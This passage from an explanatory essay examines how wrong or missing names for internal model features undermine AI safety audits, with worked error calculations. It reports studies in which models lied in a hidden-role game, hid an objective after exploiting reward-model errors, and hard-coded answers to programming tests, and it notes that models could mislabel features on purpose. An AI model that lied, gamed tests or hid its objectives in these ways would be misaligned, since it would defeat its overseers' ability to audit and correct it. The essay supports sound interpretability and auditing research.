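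Continual learning might be less of a problem for a translator than for a dictionary, because engineers would have one translator to retrain instead of millions of names to check. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that a natural language autoencoder still worked on lightly retrained versions of its model, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried. But months of learning in the world would change a system much more than light retraining does. An outdated translator might also still write fluent English, so engineers would have to keep measuring its reconstruction error on recent activity.

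Naming the states during training would require labels for what the system sees and does while it is still learning. Steerling-8B has 33,000 labelled concepts. Even if people could supply that many, they would amount to only 0.3% of Byrnes's ten million nodes, and the system would have to discover the rest by itself. Forcing every prediction through the labelled concepts would avoid unnamed states, but the system could then learn only what its designers had already thought of, which would defeat much of the purpose of learning from scratch.

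Bengio's statements would have to depend on a lower layer that turns camera images into sentences, and that layer's states, probably including state 17, would still have numbers and no names. At six in the morning, the robot's log might contain the statement "there is a person in the lobby" with a probability of 0.8. The auditor would know exactly what the statement meant and could check that the lobby was empty, but would have to examine the lower layer to find out that the robot had seen a poster.

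## How wrong names corrupt an audit and how to limit the damage

Few states in a large system will get as much attention as state 17, so an auditor has to rely on many names that nobody has checked by hand, and some of them will be wrong. The harm a wrong name does depends partly on whether the auditor is searching for a concept or reading states that are already active.

Templeton and colleagues used both prompts and names to look for safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model prompts about a concept and looked at which features became active. Machine-written names, which they compare to variable names in a program, let them see at a glance what they had found. In another experiment, they asked the model to forget a word. The model claimed it had forgotten the word, though a model of this kind can't do that. One of the features active just before the answer was for internal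 conflicts and dilemmas. When they amplified it, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. An auditor who had only searched the names for "deception" would have missed this feature.

The same fault in a name can be minor for one use and serious for the other:

| Fault | Searching for a concept | Reading an active state |
|---|---|---|
| No name | The search never returns the state | The auditor sees an unexplained number and knows that something is missing |
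| Too narrow: "person in a doorway" for any framed figure | A search for posters misses the state | The auditor believes that a person was there when it was a poster |
| Too broad: "n't contractions" for a state that responds only to "can't" | The auditor watches the state for "won't" and never finds it | The auditor learns something true but vague |
| Plainly wrong | A search for the real concept misses the state, and a search for the named one returns it by mistake | The auditor believes something false |

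A missing name does the most harm when an auditor searches for states by name, because the auditor won't notice that the unnamed state is missing from the results. In a log, the auditor can see that a state has no name, so leaving a state unnamed when its meaning is in doubt is usually better than guessing.

An inactive state can mislead an auditor even when its name is right. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. In Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages don't explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature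 as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

Most features did well on this test, but Tian and colleagues had first excluded about four fifths of their sample, including features that were too rare to test. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger. State 17 also misses some people in doorways. In the engineers' 1,000 frames, the chance of a person in a doorway is 12% overall and still about 4% when the state is inactive.

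### Searching ten million names

Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million states in a world model matter to a safety audit. A search of the names finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (all these figures are invented):

| | States that matter | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

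Only 800 of the 10,799 flagged states, or about 7%, are real finds. The rest are false alarms, because an error rate of 0.1% across nearly ten million states produces about ten thousand errors.

The false flags are mostly a nuisance, because people could review the whole list in 180 hours at a minute per state. The 200 missed states are a bigger problem, because nothing on the list points to them. Only about one unflagged state in 50,000 matters, so a person checking unflagged states at random would need more than 800 hours on average to find one.

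A better option is to run a second search that doesn't use the names, such as the one suggested earlier for states that respond to labelled examples of deception. If this search also finds 80% of the states that matter, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the two searches together find 960 and miss 40. Auditors would then have a second list to review, probably about as long as the first.

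The auditor can also use the two lists to estimate how many states are still missing. After people have reviewed both, each list contains 800 confirmed states, and 640 of those are on both. The second search therefore found 80% of the states that the first one found. If it found 80% of all the others too, the total is

800 × 800 / 640 = 1,000

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by catching some, marking them, and seeing what share of a second catch is already marked.

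The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy states. They might have 760 confirmed states in common instead of 640. Together they would have found 840, and the formula would give a total of 842. The auditor would conclude that only two states were missing, when 160 were.

### Reading a plan of 3,000 states

If 5% of the names are wrong, a plan of 3,000 states contains about 150 wrong names. Many won't matter, because they concern details such as hubcaps. But suppose the safety of the plan depends on ten of the states. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten names are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. To raise that chance to 0.95, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

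A person can check ten names in about ten minutes, but choosing which ten to check is harder. An auditor who chooses by name will skip a crucial state misnamed "hubcap styles". It is safer to choose states by their effect on the predicted outcome, as Chen and colleagues did when they ranked features by how much each contributed to a model's answer.

According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. If 0.1% of the activations in a transcript with 200,000 come from states whose names wrongly suggest deceit, an auditor reading the log will see 200 alarming entries even if the system was honest. Before treating such entries as evidence of deceit, the auditor should count how many appear in transcripts of behaviour known to be harmless.

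Many states can also have the same name. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had named by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 different names, and 82% shared theirs with at least one other feature. The experts named 101 of them "plural nouns". Knowing a feature's name still left about as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice between seven equally likely features.

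This collection probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because its most common names are mostly about singular and plural words. Shared names are also fine in a search, where one query finds the whole group. But in a log, two entries labeled "plural nouns" may come from features with different roles. According to the experts' notes, some of these features respond mainly in algebra or scientific text.

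Ordinary scores don't reveal this, because "plural nouns" can predict each feature's activity well. McCann proposes a *discrimination score*. A program finds texts that activate one feature but not a similar one, and texts that do the reverse. A language model then uses the first feature's name to tell the two sets of texts apart. A score of 0.5 means the name doesn't separate the two features at all. This takes about 32 times the resources of one ordinary score, so it is worth using only where confusing two states would change the audit's conclusion. At a minimum, a log should show each state's number beside its name.

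### Errors that share a cause

The 0.6 chance that all ten names are right applies when their errors are independent. If the names are always right or wrong together, the chance is higher, at 0.95. Errors with a common cause are still worse for an audit, because an auditor looking for danger doesn't usually need every name to be right.

If a plan to deceive someone uses ten states related to deception, one correct name among them may be enough to make the auditor look closer. If each name has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, but it rises to one in twenty if the names are always all right or all wrong together.

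Independent errors are also easier to notice. If the name "banana" appears in a delivery route, an auditor will probably suspect a mistake. But if an explainer describes every state for manipulation as "friendly conversation", the plan will read like good customer service, and each wrong name will make the others look more plausible.

Asking several explainers helps only if they make different mistakes. When three explainers are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong about a given state only 0.7% of the time. If they learned from similar text, saw the same examples and followed the same instructions, the figure could be close to 5%.

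The data can also cause many errors at once, because concepts that are rare in it often get no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. They estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion active features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent a rare concept by combining common ones. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "New York state" together pick out New York City. But an auditor who searches for the rare concept by name won't find it, and having a second explainer name the same features won't help.

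A language model can also write misleading names on purpose, so no important name should depend on a single model's word.

### Silent features in *The Secret Agenda*

Many people hope that auditors could watch for features with names like "deception". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this with a game in which players have secret allegiances. They gave each model an invented record of six rounds and the role of one side's hidden leader, and told it to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. The game had a law against lying but no way to enforce it. The other players then demanded to know the model's allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only two trials.

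The researchers then looked at features in a Gemma 2 model. Four features with machine-written names about deception or falsehood were inactive during most of the lies:

| Feature | Name | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
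| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

Adjusting more than 100 features related to deception did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, although adjusting a banana feature in the same way stopped it from mentioning bananas.

DeLeeuw and colleagues leave open whether the names are inaccurate or the features don't capture what makes the model lie. The names may well be too broad. A feature that responds to stories about betrayal could easily get the name "deception and betrayal" and have nothing to do with the model's own lies. Templeton and colleagues also warn that a model can represent lying without lying. One of the four names is limited to news, so it doesn't cover a player's claim about its allegiance in the game. Arad and colleagues found that a feature that detects a concept often does little to produce it, so the failure to stop the lies is weaker evidence about the names.

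The problem may instead be in the features. A "deception" feature could be inactive on lies in games because a narrower feature is active in its place, as happened when "starts with S" was inactive on "short". Or the model could represent this kind of lie with many features, none of which has an obvious name.

The test itself is also open to question. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is doing this or just following instructions in a story. A feature that tracked real attempts to mislead people might therefore correctly stay inactive during a game.

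This would explain the feature's behavior but would not make its name accurate. The game involves deception in the ordinary sense, and an auditor who reads "deception and manipulation" can't tell that the feature leaves out role-play. Whether an audit should count role-play as deception also depends on the audit's purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts it because a user who gets false information can suffer much the same harm whatever the model's reason for giving it.

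Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. Researchers could run the model on a plain story about a betrayal to check whether the features respond to deception at all. They could also have the model play the same game with nothing to hide. If feature 5665 is just as active, it is probably responding to the game's secret roles rather than to the lie.

In a second experiment, with 149 prompts about insider trading, the average feature activations differed clearly between responses that made the illegal trade and those that refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as a sign that activations can be useful even without names. But the features that differed most included ones for financial transactions and for quantities in structured data. A response that places an order is likely to contain a quantity, so the difference may only show which responses placed an order. An auditor can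 spot this problem only because the features have names.

### Finding a hidden objective

Named features have done better as a source of ideas. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the original auditing game, in which human teams investigated the model that added chocolate to recipes. The model exploited errors in reward models and hid this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and that sparse autoencoder features were among the tools that helped them.

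AI agents later replayed the game with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and reading its features. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. One agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested it by talking to the model.

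Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to the agents' success. Features didn't reliably help an agent that had no access to the training data, so they are probably most useful when the auditor can follow them up with other evidence. Anthropic cautions that its researchers used this game both to develop the agents and to test them.

*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours. In one set of models, an agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with autoencoder features, compared with 1 of 16 without them. The agent had seen features about AI governance, which led it to ask the model about AI laws. But other tools did better on this behaviour, and the features gave little benefit across the benchmark.

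Even a correct name doesn't always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The agents auditing it saw a relevant feature about the input and output formats of programming problems, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles. False leads can also lower the success rate of an audit. When the agents could amplify a direction for honesty, models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 36% for agents that could only chat.

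In all these games, researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with such a model would help as much with behaviour that arises naturally.

### From a lead to a finding

The bottled-water agent used what it saw inside the model to decide what to test, and an auditor should use names in the same way. The activation of a state named "deception" is a reason to investigate, but it should not go into the audit's findings until someone has looked at that moment and at other inputs that activate the state.

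Looking at those inputs matters because a state can mean different things in different data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B with the same kind of hidden objective. Feature 30277 was active where this model acted on the objective, such as when it added an unnecessary decimal place or a film recommendation. In ordinary conversations with the original model, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry terms. An explainer that saw only those conversations would probably have named it "technical content". The name would have been fairly accurate for that text, but an auditor who trusted it could have dismissed the most useful feature in the model.

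The researchers found the feature by measuring which features were most active on training conversations and reading the passages. They did not run another auditing game, so it is unknown whether the feature would have led a team to the objective. But an auditor who saw "technical content" active on a film recommendation would have had good reason to look at the examples.

Checking the flagged states with a second method can remove many false leads. Suppose this follow-up test confirms 90% of the states that matter and 5% of the others. Applied to the 10,799 states flagged earlier, it would leave 720 real finds and about 500 false ones, raising the share of real finds from 7% to 59%. It would also reject 80 states that matter, so the auditor could keep a list of rejected states for later review.

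This calculation assumes that the second method makes different mistakes from the first. Choosing such a method is harder than it sounds, even if it is a detector that doesn't use names. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published detectors for lies or deception on cases that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square brackets. A detector that tracks obedience rather than truth will rate the wrong answer as more truthful.

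Each of the eight detectors failed at least one of three such tests. A new detector passed all three, though the same researchers designed both it and the tests. A detector therefore needs this kind of test before an auditor uses it to confirm a name. Changing the state and watching the system's behaviour is often a better check, because it doesn't rely on the same labelled examples.

Explainers should also be free to answer "unknown". In the plan of 3,000 states, an explainer might answer "unknown" for 600, including 100 of the 150 it would otherwise have named wrongly. The other 2,400 names would then contain 50 errors, or about 2% instead of 5%, and a person could review the 600 unnamed states in ten hours. But auditors must not treat "unknown" as "harmless". If the predicted outcome of a plan depends heavily on unnamed states, the auditor should report that part of the plan as unaudited.

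### The record for state 17

An auditor can do most of this only if somebody kept the evidence for each name. McCann found that 70 of the 722 features had notes from the experts, and that over half of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". A log that stores only the short name omits these qualifications. At a thousand characters per state, records for ten million states would take about ten gigabytes, so storage is no reason to leave out the evidence.

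Using the engineers' results from the 1,000 labelled frames, the record for state 17 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What activates it | Framed figure: a person in a doorway, a poster or a reflection |
| What it does | The robot brakes when engineers force it on in an empty corridor; effect of switching it off unknown |
| Score | Fits 92 of 100 active frames; active on 92 of the 135 frames that fit |
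| Evidence | All 100 active frames, near misses and results of the braking test, stored with this record |
| Scope | Office camera in March; not tested in the warehouse, at night or with wheelchairs |
| Exceptions | Eight active frames unexplained |
| Similar states | State 52, active on 32 of the 40 frames of people in doorways that state 17 misses |
| Author and date | Two engineers, working separately, in March; replaces "person in a doorway" |

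Now the auditor reads that state 17 was active in the lobby at six in the morning. The auditor can't tell from the score whether this was a person, a poster or a reflection, because the score comes from frames recorded throughout the day, when far more people were around than at six. So the auditor opens the frame from that moment and sees a poster.

If the robot hadn't kept the frame, the auditor could check the building's door records. These are a better check than a second detector using the same camera, because that detector might also mistake the poster for a person. If the door records were also missing, the right entry in the audit would be "framed figure, cause unknown".

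The record would also help the auditor read a log from May, after the robot's month in the furniture showroom. The auditor would see that the name dates from March and that nobody had tested it outside the office, and could rerun the stored frames before relying on the name.
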